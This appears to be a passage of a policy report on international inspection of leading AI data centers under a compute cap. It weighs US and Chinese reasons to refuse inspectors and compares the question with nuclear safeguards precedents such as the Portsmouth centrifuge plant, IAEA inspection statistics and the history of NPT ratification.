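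This version answers the objection much better, so the exclusion comes from the two-member council, not from binding inspection. But the two states whose consent matters most would be harder to persuade. The United States might accept Chinese inspectors in exchange for access to Chinese data centers, but most of the other thirteen governments with a vote on American sites would have less to offer.

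Argentina and Brazil, two countries with rival nuclear programs, combined mutual and international inspection. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, which sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. Later that year they signed an agreement that brought in the IAEA. The United States and China could do something similar, using their own inspectors to reassure each other and an international team to report to everyone else. However, Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons to protect, so they probably risked less by admitting outsiders.

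A voluntary offer might still be a useful first step. Baker points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed weaker ones: the IAEA's non-proliferation work grew from research reactors to all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones. Baker recommends starting AI inspection with an incomplete system whose legal powers let governments close the gaps quickly when they want to. The American nuclear offer had no path to compulsory inspection and is still voluntary 46 years after it took effect. An AI offer intended as a first step should therefore include a date on which inspection becomes compulsory.

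## The case against admitting international inspectors to leading AI data centers

Inspecting the leading AI states would require the American and Chinese governments to let foreign officials into data centers that hold their most valuable technology. They would have to consent to each site under a voluntary offer, but only once, before ratification, under a binding treaty. Either government could refuse, and would have good reasons to do so.

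### What the two governments have said

American officials have rejected international control of AI many times, in nearly the same words. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejects "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Arms Control Association, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). That October, in a speech for a General Assembly committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" (*Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, 2025). In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September 2026 he warned the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed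 to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, was a little more flexible in June. He called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" that try to govern, but he saw possible benefits in coordinating with other countries on "real-world harms" such as cyberattacks (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms,’* 2026).

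These remarks all concern governance. A government can oppose a global AI regulator and still want inspectors to check whether a rival is keeping a narrow agreement. The United States also called compliance with arms control agreements "essential" in the October speech.

China is friendlier to the UN. On September 23, 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, called for a global framework with broad consensus, and defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), contains nothing about inspection, and the framework he wants could include inspectors or consist entirely of shared standards. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed to international oversight" within the UN, but this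 is the newspaper's description, not a Chinese commitment. When more than 20 mostly European governments urged binding safety measures that September, China and the United States both abstained, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme' as Amodei and Altman head* (2026).

The United States and China have agreed on some steps that are less intrusive than inspection and leave each government in control of what it discloses. Before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two governments would share methods for testing models and create a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he announced an agreement that humans would always take part in military decisions that use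 AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting does not describe a specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Neither government seems to have said publicly whether it would let foreign inspectors into a data center, so the case for refusing has to be based mainly on how inspection could harm them.

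### What inspectors might learn

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The theft of eight kilograms of plutonium from a storage site would show up in the next inventory, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the company might never notice.

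A visit could help someone prepare a later theft of a model's weights. An inspector who also reported to an intelligence service could note which network equipment the site uses, how staff get past the guards and where the cables leave the building. Theft during the visit itself is less likely, because the weights can't be seen by walking between racks of chips, and copying them would take a connection to the machines or a stolen password while escorts watched. Some companies also design their own chips, and an engineer could learn a good deal from seeing how they cool and connect thousands of them.

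The same knowledge could help someone attack the site. Data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. Satellites can show where the large ones are, but not which transformer or cooling pump lacks a backup. Inspection also doesn't protect a site from attack, since the United States and Israel have attacked Iranian nuclear sites that were under safeguards. This doesn't mean that inspectors' information guided the attacks, but a general deciding whether to admit foreigners would probably consider that possibility.

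Daley argues that this problem is built into arms control. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that the access a state needs to confirm a rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. He thinks AI makes this worse because better analysis extracts more from the same information. Suppose an American company gives inspectors detailed records of its power use in 2027, after its engineers judge them harmless. By 2029 a rival's AI might be able to work out from those records how the company trained its model.

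China would have further reasons to refuse. An accurate inventory of a data center in Shenzhen might reveal chips smuggled past American export controls and help American prosecutors find the supplier. It would also show how good China's own chips are. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in building its own chip industry, and Chinese officials may prefer to leave him uncertain.

Some American companies are more open to scrutiny than these arguments suggest. On September 12, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking that independent evaluators get complete access to the leading labs. Roytburg reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly supported Amodei's call, which also asked companies to slow down. Amodei later suggested to the Security Council that governments build systems for evaluating and verifying frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN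 meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). But an independent evaluator under contract with Anthropic poses much less risk to the company than an inspector who might report to Beijing.

### Military work on shared machines

Inspectors who count the fuel at a power reactor learn nothing about an air force base that buys its electricity, because the fuel is the same whoever the customer is. The United States could therefore put its ordinary commercial reactors on the eligible list without much worry about revealing anything about their customers.

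A data center can use the same chips to serve a bank and an intelligence agency on the same afternoon, and software can switch the chips between them without changing how the building looks. The nuclear exclusion for direct national security significance applies to places, so it poorly suits secret work that moves around. Excluding every site with any military use could deny inspectors access to important commercial computing, but if only purely military sites were excluded, inspectors could end up beside machines processing classified data.

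Dividing the building would protect the secrets but weaken the cap. In a data center with 100,000 chips, the operator might close off a tenth of them for military work. At 4×10^14 operations a second each, those 10,000 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about three days. In two months, they could match the computation used to train GPT-4.

The government could instead move its classified work into separate buildings, at some expense, and open the commercial ones to inspectors. That works for civilian services such as storing a bank's records, as it does for civilian reactors. It works less well for training, because a commercial model can be a military asset wherever a company trains it. The United States said in its October 2025 speech that it was integrating AI into its armed forces. If those forces depend on a commercial model, an official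 could reasonably argue that training the model in an ordinary Texas data center has direct national security significance.

The US government kept its gaseous diffusion plants off the list of facilities eligible for international inspection, even though they also supplied civil reactors, and it would be tempted to treat its best data centers the same way.

### If the rival cheats

In a 2025 interview, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might not pause too. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) calls this the assurance dilemma, in which neither side knows whether the other will keep a deal, even one that would benefit both. The worry applies equally to a compute cap.

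Inspection can relieve that worry only at the places inspectors reach. Suppose both countries admit inspectors to their declared data centers, but China also runs a secret one. With inspectors watching, American companies would obey the cap while China trained a larger model at its secret site. An American hawk might add that journalists, shareholders and disgruntled employees make an American data center harder to keep secret than a Chinese one. A Chinese hawk could answer that the United States has more places to hide a large run because it has most of the world's advanced clusters.

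A government that expects to win the AI race has less reason to accept any monitoring. Daley imagines an agreement requiring the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance. Both might want it if neither expected a small lead to last, since it would spare them damaging surprises. But if a large enough lead gives a lasting and decisive advantage, the leader gains more by keeping its progress secret.

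Bessent seems closer to the second view. According to AsiaOne, he said after the Shenzhen meeting that American labs had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He wasn't discussing inspection, however. If China could close that lead within months, Daley's first case would be more relevant.

### What computation leaves behind

Nuclear inspectors can often measure what a plant did months earlier. Uranium enriched to 90 percent can still be told apart from reactor fuel at 4 percent, and if 20 fuel assemblies have left a Japanese reactor without a record, a later count will still be 20 short.

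Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse write that computations "do not leave physical traces". Suppose 10,000 chips answer customers' questions in March, train a forbidden model in April and go back to customers in May. An inspector who arrives in June finds the same 10,000 chips and can't tell from examining them what they did in April. The trained model still exists, but the operator could have moved it to another country. Usage logs would help if the operator hadn't altered them. Electricity bills would help less, because lawful work can use just as much power.

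Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse raise a second difficulty, deciding how often to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can work from a state's "breakout time", meaning how long it would need to make enough material for one bomb. Nobody can predict AI capabilities well enough to calculate an equivalent. This is a bigger problem for a limit on what models can do than for a compute cap, because the time needed to exceed a cap can be estimated from the number of chips. If 100,000 chips need about a month to reach 10^26 FLOP, visits every two weeks would take place during any such run, though the inspectors would still have to recognize it.

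The objection also applies more to what chips compute than to the chips themselves. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI version of each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programs. Several of the agency's tools, such as collecting public information and inviting voluntary reports, don't depend on measuring nuclear material. Krawec notes that critics have often dismissed the comparison with the IAEA as unworkable, usually citing general differences between the technologies.

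Krawec considers a confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data center the closest equivalent to a nuclear inventory. She thinks such a list is unlikely for now because no international body has the power to demand it. This political obstacle would disappear if governments created such a body. Inspectors could then compare the list with the hardware in the racks, much as nuclear inspectors in Japan compare fuel records with fuel assemblies.

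The objection that computing leaves no trace mostly doesn't apply to a cap on total computing capacity, because inspectors can easily count chips once they have access to them. It does apply to a cap on training runs, because inspectors would need reliable records or instruments from the time of the run, when the company's secrets are in the machines.

### The centrifuges at Portsmouth

The United States admitted inspectors to the Portsmouth centrifuge plant from 1983 to 1985, which suggests that secrecy alone is not enough to rule out inspection. A country that learned how to build a good centrifuge could use it to make material for bombs. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch contractor, had already taken centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used the technology in its weapons program.

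Six countries worked out how to inspect uranium centrifuge plants without giving away the designs. According to Houck, the Hexapartite Safeguards Project brought together Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany, along with inspectors from the IAEA and Euratom. They needed a way for inspectors to confirm that a plant made only low-enriched uranium, as its operator had declared.

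The solution was to let inspectors into the cascade halls, where the centrifuges stood, to look around and measure radiation. The most sensitive parts of a centrifuge are inside its casing, which an inspector does not need to open to look for unexpected pipes between machines or to measure the radiation from the uranium gas inside a pipe. Houck counts the method among the project's most notable achievements because it protected commercial secrets and other confidential details of how the plants worked.

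The method is called limited-frequency unannounced access. Limiting how often inspectors visited reduced what they could learn by repeated observation and made the disruption predictable. The visits had to be unannounced because an operator with a week's warning might be able to stop making highly enriched uranium and put the pipes back as they were.

Portsmouth is good evidence against a blanket refusal to admit inspectors, because leaking its technology would have been at least as dangerous as leaking a company's trade secrets. But the test was short and incomplete, since the plant never began regular operations. Formal talks on the detailed inspection rules began in November 1984 and were still under way when Houck wrote in 1985. By then, inspectors had made only ad hoc visits, which began when the first nuclear material arrived.

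The six countries, which did not include the Soviet Union, were also on friendly terms, and several had their own centrifuge programs. Their experts knew which details needed protection and wanted the rules to protect them.

Protective rules can also obstruct inspectors. Houck mentions an American site where the government had to intervene to keep health and safety measures from compromising the inspectors' right of access. A data center's security staff could unintentionally obstruct inspectors in the same way.

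### From centrifuges to chips

The Portsmouth method suits the parts of a data center that inspectors can check from outside the machines. They could count racks, read the main electricity meter and follow the cables between halls. The cables are the closest equivalent to Portsmouth's pipes, because training one large model usually requires fast links among thousands of chips, just as high enrichment requires centrifuges to be connected in the right way. The company could cover its screens and take any photographs itself. Inspectors could visit without warning, up to an agreed number of times a year.

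American and Chinese engineers could also write the access rules together before the first visit, as the six countries did. They would trust one another far less than those countries did, but they would know better than diplomats which details a competitor could use.

The radiation measurement is much harder to copy in a data center. At Portsmouth, inspectors could measure the gas's enrichment from outside the pipe without learning how the centrifuge worked. In a data center, they want to know what the chips are computing, which can itself be secret. The training code and data would help inspectors determine whether a run broke the cap, but would also show a competitor how to build the model. Total power use reveals less about the computation, which protects secrets better but makes it harder to judge whether a run is lawful.

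Occasional surprise visits would also catch less at a data center than at an enrichment plant. An operator who had rearranged the pipes at Portsmouth would have needed time to restore them, but a data center operator could stop a forbidden computation within seconds of the inspectors reaching the gate. The inspectors would find the chips idle or serving customers, and would need trustworthy records to know what had been running a minute earlier.

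Even if the American and Chinese governments accepted the lesson of Portsmouth, they might let inspectors into a data center to count chips and trace cables but refuse any access that revealed the details of a training run.

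## How much inspection the nuclear powers have received

Inspectors have visited very few sites under the nuclear agreements, and the rules about what they may see matter only at those sites. In 2019 the United States had 273 sites eligible for inspection. The IAEA inspected one of them, four times, for a total of 11 person-days. Jordan, which had one nuclear facility and two minor locations, received 10 person-days. These figures come from the IAEA's *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020), a restricted document that a law blog has posted online.

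The American figure is unrepresentative. Britain and France received much more inspection that year, and in the early years of the American agreement, inspectors came to the United States more often and visited plants that foreign competitors cared about.

### The American inspections of the 1980s

In February 1981 the IAEA selected Exxon's fuel factory in Washington State and two power reactors, Rancho Seco in California and Trojan in Oregon, for inspection. Houck says the IAEA chose these reactors partly because they were in the same part of the country as the factory, which was convenient for the inspectors.

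Inspectors visited each reactor about every two months, and each visit took one to six person-days. They checked the operator's records, the seals on the reactor vessel and the cameras watching the used fuel. They also verified the stocks by counting the fuel assemblies and measuring a random sample, with a neutron counter for new fuel and a detector for the faint glow that used fuel gives off under water. The work averaged 20 person-days a year at Rancho Seco and 25 at Trojan, where the company kept some of the records at its headquarters. Inspections at the factory took about 55, which brought the American total to roughly 100 person-days a year, or the annual fieldwork of two inspectors.

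In July 1983 the IAEA selected another fuel factory, owned by Combustion Engineering in Connecticut, and two reactors in Arkansas and California that used its fuel. It dropped the three earlier sites that November and continued to rotate sites until 1988. Rotation gave more companies experience with inspections, but when Houck wrote in 1985, Exxon's 0.1 percent was still the only estimate of the cost.

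Von Baeckmann gives totals for 1986. Inspectors spent about 900 person-days in the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union that year, and about 7,400 in states without nuclear weapons. The four nuclear-weapon states therefore received about 11 percent of the total, at nine sites:

- **United States:** a fuel factory and two power reactors
- **Britain:** a centrifuge enrichment plant, a pond for used fuel and a plutonium store
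- **France:** a used-fuel pond at a reprocessing plant
- **Soviet Union:** a power reactor and a research reactor

The figure of 11 percent can make inspections look more extensive than they were, because it is a share of the work the IAEA was doing, and equal treatment would have required far more. Von Baeckmann remarked that inspections never reached the level suggested early on, a fifth to a third of the effort needed for full coverage, and a rough calculation is consistent with this. In the early 1970s, governments had expected full coverage to double the IAEA's work. If that was still true in 1986, full coverage would have taken about 7,400 more person-days, a fifth of which is almost 1,500.

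Much of the 900 person-days also had little to do with reassuring competitors. Von Baeckmann says a major part went to sites the IAEA had selected to meet obligations under older agreements.

### One American site out of 273

By 2019 China had joined the other four nuclear-weapon states in accepting voluntary safeguards, and the five had 400 eligible sites. They received 392 person-days of inspection that year, about 6 percent of a world total of some 6,700. Since 1986 the IAEA's inspection effort had fallen by about a fifth worldwide and by more than half in the nuclear-weapon states.

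The American decline was steeper, from about 100 person-days a year to 11. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has put more than 250 licensed sites on the eligible list since 1980, and IAEA inspectors have visited twelve of them, according to its page *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, last updated in December 2020. The NRC's count excludes government sites such as the Portsmouth centrifuge plant. Houck names six licensed sites that the IAEA had selected by the summer of 1983, so it selected about six more over the next 37 years. Four licensed sites were also sending the IAEA their accounts, the same number as in 1985.

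The IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in each nuclear-weapon state, but its annual report lists the sites under safeguards. The last column of the table uses the list for 2024, as given in the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026). The other columns come from the restricted report for 2019.

| State | Eligible sites, 2019 | Inspections, 2019 | Person-days, 2019 | Sites under safeguards, 2024 |
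|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 273 | 4 | 11 | 1 storage site |
| United Kingdom | 61 | 43 | 200 | 1 enrichment plant, 2 storage sites |
| France | 17 | 23 | 110 | 1 enrichment plant, 1 reprocessing plant, 1 fuel factory |
| China | 26 | 8 | 67 | 1 enrichment plant, 1 power reactor |
| Russia | 23 | 1 | 4 | 1 storage site |

Hiroshima for Global Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to NWS and Non-Parties to the NPT* (2024) gives the same numbers and types of site for 2022. France and Britain publish their own inspection counts. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace cites 10 visits and 61 person-days for France in 2024, and 37 inspections for Britain. The French total is little more than half the IAEA's figure for 2019, though the two sources may count differently.

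"Token" is a fair description of the inspection the United States has received. If an AI inspectorate visited American data centers at the same rate, it would inspect at most one of 200 eligible sites.

Inspectors spent 200 person-days at three British sites in 2019. That was more than they spent in Argentina (198) or Brazil (181), where safeguards cover the whole civil industry.

Inspection in 2019 was far below full coverage, even by the standard of the 67 states that the IAEA inspected most lightly. In those states, which included Japan, the IAEA had concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and it averaged about seven person-days of inspection per nuclear facility. At that rate, the 400 eligible sites in the nuclear-weapon states would have needed about 2,900 person-days. The actual total was 392, which is less than a fifth of that (580), as was also the case in 1986. The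 American sites alone would have needed about 2,000 person-days, and the United States received roughly half of one percent of that.

Britain's 61 sites would need about 440 by the same method. Britain received nearly half of that, more than the early suggestion called for. The true share is probably lower, because complicated plants like those at Sellafield need far more inspection than an average site.

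### Enrichment plants, fuel factories and reactors

The totals also hide large differences between industries. In 2019 the IAEA spent 288 of its 392 person-days at three enrichment plants, in Britain, France and China. That was an average of 96 per plant, compared with an average of 69 at the five enrichment plants in the 67 states. An enrichment company in one of those states would therefore have had little reason to complain that the British plant was inspected less strictly.

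A fuel company in the 67 states would have a much better complaint. Those states had 27 fuel factories under safeguards, where inspectors spent 804 person-days. The five nuclear-weapon states had one factory under safeguards, in France, where inspectors spent one person-day. Inspectors also made 515 visits to power reactors in the 67 states and none to those in the nuclear-weapon states.

In 2019, a German fuel manufacturer could no longer point to inspectors in an American competitor's factory, as it could when inspectors were at Exxon's. West German and Japanese companies had cared most about this comparison in 1967, and it had almost disappeared.

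The inspection burden had also shrunk by 2019, at least for power reactors. Reactors in the 67 states averaged about five person-days of inspection each that year, while the American reactors Rancho Seco and Trojan had received 20 or more in the early 1980s. Cameras, remote monitoring and greater confidence in a state's whole program let the IAEA visit less often. An uninspected American reactor today therefore has a smaller advantage over an inspected Japanese one than it would have had in 1981.

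### Why the IAEA inspects so few sites

In 2019 the IAEA could have selected any of the 272 other sites on the American list, so American refusal does not explain why those sites went uninspected. Governments do limit what the IAEA can inspect by leaving sites off their lists, as the United States did with its gaseous diffusion plants. China and Russia offered far fewer sites, but even there the IAEA selected only four of the 49 available.

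The simplest reason the IAEA has inspected so little in the nuclear-weapon states is a lack of money. In 1988, von Baeckmann described the agency as short of funds, and governments were already suggesting that it cut inspections in those states further. The pressure on its resources has continued. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 31 percent between 2009 and 2019, and in 2019 the agency had 269 inspectors. In 2025, the head of its safeguards department, Massimo Aparo, said that its workload would keep growing as more countries turned to nuclear power.

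In 2019 the agency spent about €20.3 million of its regular budget on safeguards in Japan and €6.3 million on safeguards in Germany. It spent €2.2 million in Britain, €1.4 million in France and €0.8 million in China, which together made up about 3 percent of the €142.9 million total.

Extra contributions from governments, rather than the IAEA's regular budget, paid for inspections in the United States and Russia. The United States provided about €19 million of the €28 million in extra contributions allotted to safeguards that year. It could presumably have paid for more inspections at home if it had wanted them.

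An inspector's time is also better spent outside the nuclear-weapon states. Iran received 1,103 person-days of inspection in 2019, nearly three times as many as the five nuclear-weapon states combined. Secretly diverted uranium might help Iran build its first bomb, while the same amount taken from an American civil site would add only slightly to an arsenal of thousands of warheads. The United States could also lawfully withdraw that uranium from safeguards.

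To plan inspections, IAEA staff work out how a state could get material for a bomb and estimate how long each route would take. They then plan the most inspection for short routes that involve sensitive material. This has little point for a state that already has bombs. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the newest version of the method to 45 states, all without nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) says that the agency would consider the voluntary-offer states only after adapting the method for other groups, and that safeguards had to stay within existing resources.

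The criteria for selecting sites also favor a short list. A few advanced plants can meet the Australian compromise's aim of covering new technology and competitive industries, and one store of plutonium can meet an old obligation to keep a certain amount under inspection. Once the IAEA has selected these sites, the American agreement does not require it to add more.

An AI inspectorate would also have budget problems, but it would not have the same reason to focus on other countries, because the United States and China would be the states best able to exceed a compute cap. A voluntary offer for AI could lead to more inspection than the American nuclear offer has. But if it copied the nuclear rules, governments could still save money by letting the number of visits fall.

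### Better instruments and tighter accounts

Much of the practical benefit came early, when inspectors were still learning to work in large commercial plants. Houck describes several improvements made at American sites. Inspectors used a ring of neutron detectors to measure how much fissile uranium a finished fuel assembly contained, without taking it apart. They also used a better scale that let them weigh heavy cylinders of uranium gas without moving them out of storage.

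The British enrichment plant was the test site for a "yes/no" measurement on the pipes that carry uranium gas. The measurement shows whether the uranium is highly enriched, which is enough to detect a serious violation. Von Baeckmann considers it a good example of new safeguards technology developed in a nuclear-weapon state.

American officials also had to deal with ordinary administrative problems. The IAEA had trouble getting its equipment through US customs until someone found a 1957 regulation that exempted it. Plants changed their schedules at the last minute, which inconvenienced the inspectors. The IAEA often could not match one country's record of a shipment of nuclear material with another's, so in 1984 the United States began going through the mismatches one by one with its trading partners. This made other countries' accounts easier to verify too.

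### Weapons material and civil plutonium

In 1988 von Baeckmann expected inspections in nuclear-weapon states to become more important once arms reductions began. If a government moved material out of weapons, inspectors could check that it stayed in civil use. President Clinton's 1993 offer partly tested this idea by putting surplus uranium in Tennessee and surplus plutonium in Washington State under inspection.

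That was probably the most important use of the American agreement, because the material came from the weapons program. But not all of it stayed under inspection. The uranium in Tennessee must have been removed by the end of 2019, when the IAEA had no highly enriched uranium under safeguards in any of the five nuclear-weapon states. Diluting it into reactor fuel would have made it much harder to use in weapons again, but the IAEA's totals do not show what happened to it.

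The five nuclear-weapon states had about 10,900 significant quantities of separated plutonium under safeguards at the end of 2019, including plutonium in fresh fuel. At 8 kilograms each, that is roughly 88 tonnes, or about 91 percent of all the separated plutonium under IAEA safeguards worldwide. Britain and France presumably held most of it, since both have reprocessed used fuel on a large scale.

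The IAEA could monitor a very large amount of weapons-usable material by visiting a few stores and plants, so the number of inspected sites alone doesn't show how much the voluntary offers covered. Inspecting all four selected storage sites in 2019 took 89 person-days. If a few data centers held most of a country's advanced chips, an AI inspectorate could similarly monitor most of those chips by visiting a few sites.

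### What the annual conclusion covers

Every year the IAEA publishes a conclusion for each group of states. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states had remained in peaceful activities. This is its strongest finding, because it covers both declared and undeclared material. For another 92 states, it concluded only that the declared material had remained in peaceful activities.

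The IAEA's conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states is narrower still. For 2024, it again concluded only that safeguarded material at the selected sites had stayed in peaceful use or been lawfully withdrawn from safeguards. In the United States, the conclusion covered one storage site and did not extend to power reactors, fuel factories or the weapons complex.

For 2019, the IAEA reported no withdrawals from selected sites in France, Russia, Britain or the United States, which implies that China had made at least one. For 2022, it named only France, Russia and Britain as having made none, so the United States had apparently made at least one too.

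The IAEA has also changed how it describes what inspectors looked for. In 2019 it reported no indication of the "diversion" of safeguarded material in the five states. For 2024 it reported no indication of "undeclared withdrawal". The newer term is more accurate because a declared withdrawal is lawful whatever the material is for.

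## Whether the nuclear offers won over the states that objected

The US State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation says the American and British offers were "instrumental" in getting key industrialized countries to accept the NPT. DTIRP uses almost the same words. Both offices belong to the government that made the larger offer, so the claim needs checking against what West Germany, Japan and Italy wrote and did.

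West Germany provides the best evidence that the offers won over states that objected. When its government signed the treaty on November 28, 1969, it issued a 19-point statement, which appears in English in IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020), a page from a lawyers' group that opposes nuclear weapons. In point 18 the government stressed the "vital importance" it attached to the American and British promises, for the sake of equal opportunities in business and science. It presumably cared about these promises, since it repeated the point when it ratified the treaty in 1975, just after saying it understood that safeguards would not put its nuclear industry at a disadvantage abroad.

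Von Baeckmann cites point 18 to support his view that inspections in the nuclear-weapon states had "contributed significantly" to other countries' acceptance of safeguards. But West Germany wrote point 18 almost nine years before the first agreement for such inspections took effect, so it can only show that the promise of inspections mattered.

### Ratification came before inspection

West Germany, Italy and Japan ratified the treaty before either offer had taken effect. The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1976) records the West German and Italian ratifications, and the Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament's *Treaty Text* gives the date of Japan's. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor dates Italy's safeguards agreement to February 1977.

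| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1967 | West Germany, Japan and Italy object to unequal inspection |
| December 1967 | The United States and Britain make their offers |
| January 1969 | Italy signs the NPT |
| November 1969 | West Germany signs |
| February 1970 | Japan signs |
| April 1973 | Euratom and its non-nuclear members, including West Germany and Italy, sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA |
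| November 1973 | The IAEA agrees in principle to treat Japan like Euratom |
| May 1975 | West Germany and Italy ratify the NPT |
| June 1976 | Japan ratifies |
| 1977 | The safeguards agreements covering all three countries take effect |
| August 1978 | Britain's voluntary-offer agreement takes effect |
| December 1980 | The American agreement takes effect |

West Germany and Italy had therefore been bound by the treaty for more than five years, and Japan for more than four, when the United States kept its promise.

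The states that objected could not have waited for the United States to carry out Johnson's offer first, because the offer depended on safeguards already applying under the treaty. *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975), an internal Japanese foreign ministry paper in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, states that the United States made its formal proposal to the IAEA in 1972 on the premise that Japan and West Germany would undergo equivalent inspections. If the United States had backed out after they accepted inspections, the objectors would still have had inspectors in their factories.

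### What the three governments held out for

The conditions a government sets for ratifying probably show its priorities better than the promises it welcomes. In point 17 of its statement, West Germany said it would not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had reached an agreement that met points 13 to 16. Those points protected Euratom's work, limited inspectors to nuclear material at strategic points, let each state interpret the export rules for itself and called for a fair division of costs. West Germany did not make ratification depend on point 18, which dealt with the American and British offers.

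All five non-nuclear members of Euratom had agreed in July 1968 to delay ratification for the sake of a satisfactory agreement with the IAEA. Once they had one, the West German government sent the NPT to parliament with a long memorandum, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973). It lists the American and British promises among many results of the negotiations. But in its final assessment of what the treaty meant for civil nuclear energy, the government singled out five gains:

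- freedom of research and development
- a share in the civil benefits of weapons work
- safeguards confined to the treaty's purpose
- inspection at strategic points
- a place for Euratom in the inspection agreement

It left the offers out.

The offers may still have been important. By 1969 West Germany already had them as public promises, so it had more reason to bargain over the Euratom agreement, which still had to be negotiated. The offers may have had most of their effect in the winter of 1967–68. The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 had left the inspection article blank. Johnson announced the American offer on December 2, and the two governments presented a complete draft less than seven weeks later.

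But Euratom's members also received other concessions in the same negotiations. *Aufzeichnung des Ministerialdirektors Ruete* (1969), by a West German official, describes a secret American note of November 13, 1967, which assured them that the United States would consider the state of their talks with the IAEA before it ratified. The final article allowed states to make a joint agreement with the agency. At West Germany's request, the negotiators also dropped a clause that would have imposed IAEA safeguards on Euratom automatically if the talks ran late. These concessions make the effect of Johnson's speech very hard to isolate.

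Japan was less satisfied with the offers. The Japan Times' *U.S. clashed over IAEA inspections in 1960s* (2012) reports that in 1969, more than a year after Johnson's speech, Japanese officials were still arguing for equality with the United States. They met strong American resistance and asked for the same treatment as Euratom instead. In November 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to apply the same inspection methods and workload in Japan as in Euratom if Japan organized its own system of accounting for nuclear material. The foreign ministry's 1975 paper gives this far more space than the American and British offers, which get one short paragraph.

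Japan was now comparing its treatment with Euratom's rather than with that of the United States. Parity with Euratom meant being inspected no more heavily than West Germany, whether or not anyone inspected American plants. The standard safeguards agreement of 1971 also reduced the burden of inspection directly. According to the 1975 paper, it "fully reflects Japan's position" and made safeguards simpler and better at protecting industrial secrets than the ones Japan already had. Another record in the Wilson Center Digital Archive shows that Japan had also asked for the treaty's main text to protect civil nuclear work, which Article IV does.

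There is less evidence about Italy. Its president welcomed Johnson's offer, but when the government signed the treaty it postponed ratification, officially to wait for the Euratom agreement. Arbatova, in a Soviet article on Italian nuclear policy, notes that Italy then waited another two years. It ratified three days before the treaty's first review conference, where only parties had full rights. A seat at that conference explains the timing better than American inspections, which were still years away.

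Arbatova also casts doubt on whether inspection was ever the main problem. In June 1974 Roberto Gaja, the diplomat who had complained to American officials in 1967, published a newspaper article under a pseudonym that Arbatova says called for Italian nuclear weapons. If so, his objections to the treaty may have been partly objections to giving up the bomb. Arbatova was hardly neutral about the Italian right, but Japan offers a similar example. In 1973 its government said publicly that the nuclear powers needed to work on disarmament before Japan would ratify. The Japan Times' *Japan refused to promise NPT passage in '73 statement with U.S* (2008) reports that, according to declassified documents, the government really wanted to avoid upsetting members of the ruling party who favored a Japanese bomb.

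### Alliances and uranium

Security mattered at least as much to West Germany as inspection did. Before signing, the government told American diplomats that the treaty was acceptable only on the assumption that NATO, or something similar, would continue to exist. It also asked for a statement that Washington would make public if necessary, as *Telegram 14146 From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State* shows. Secretary of State William Rogers reaffirmed the American guarantees on the day West Germany signed, according to a summary of *State Department Telegram 199360 to US Embassy Bonn* (1969).

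West Germany was also giving up less than it might seem, because it had already promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. The NPT extended that promise to acquiring weapons from others and made it binding toward every party to the treaty, so Chancellor Willy Brandt exaggerated slightly when he said that signing involved no new renunciation.

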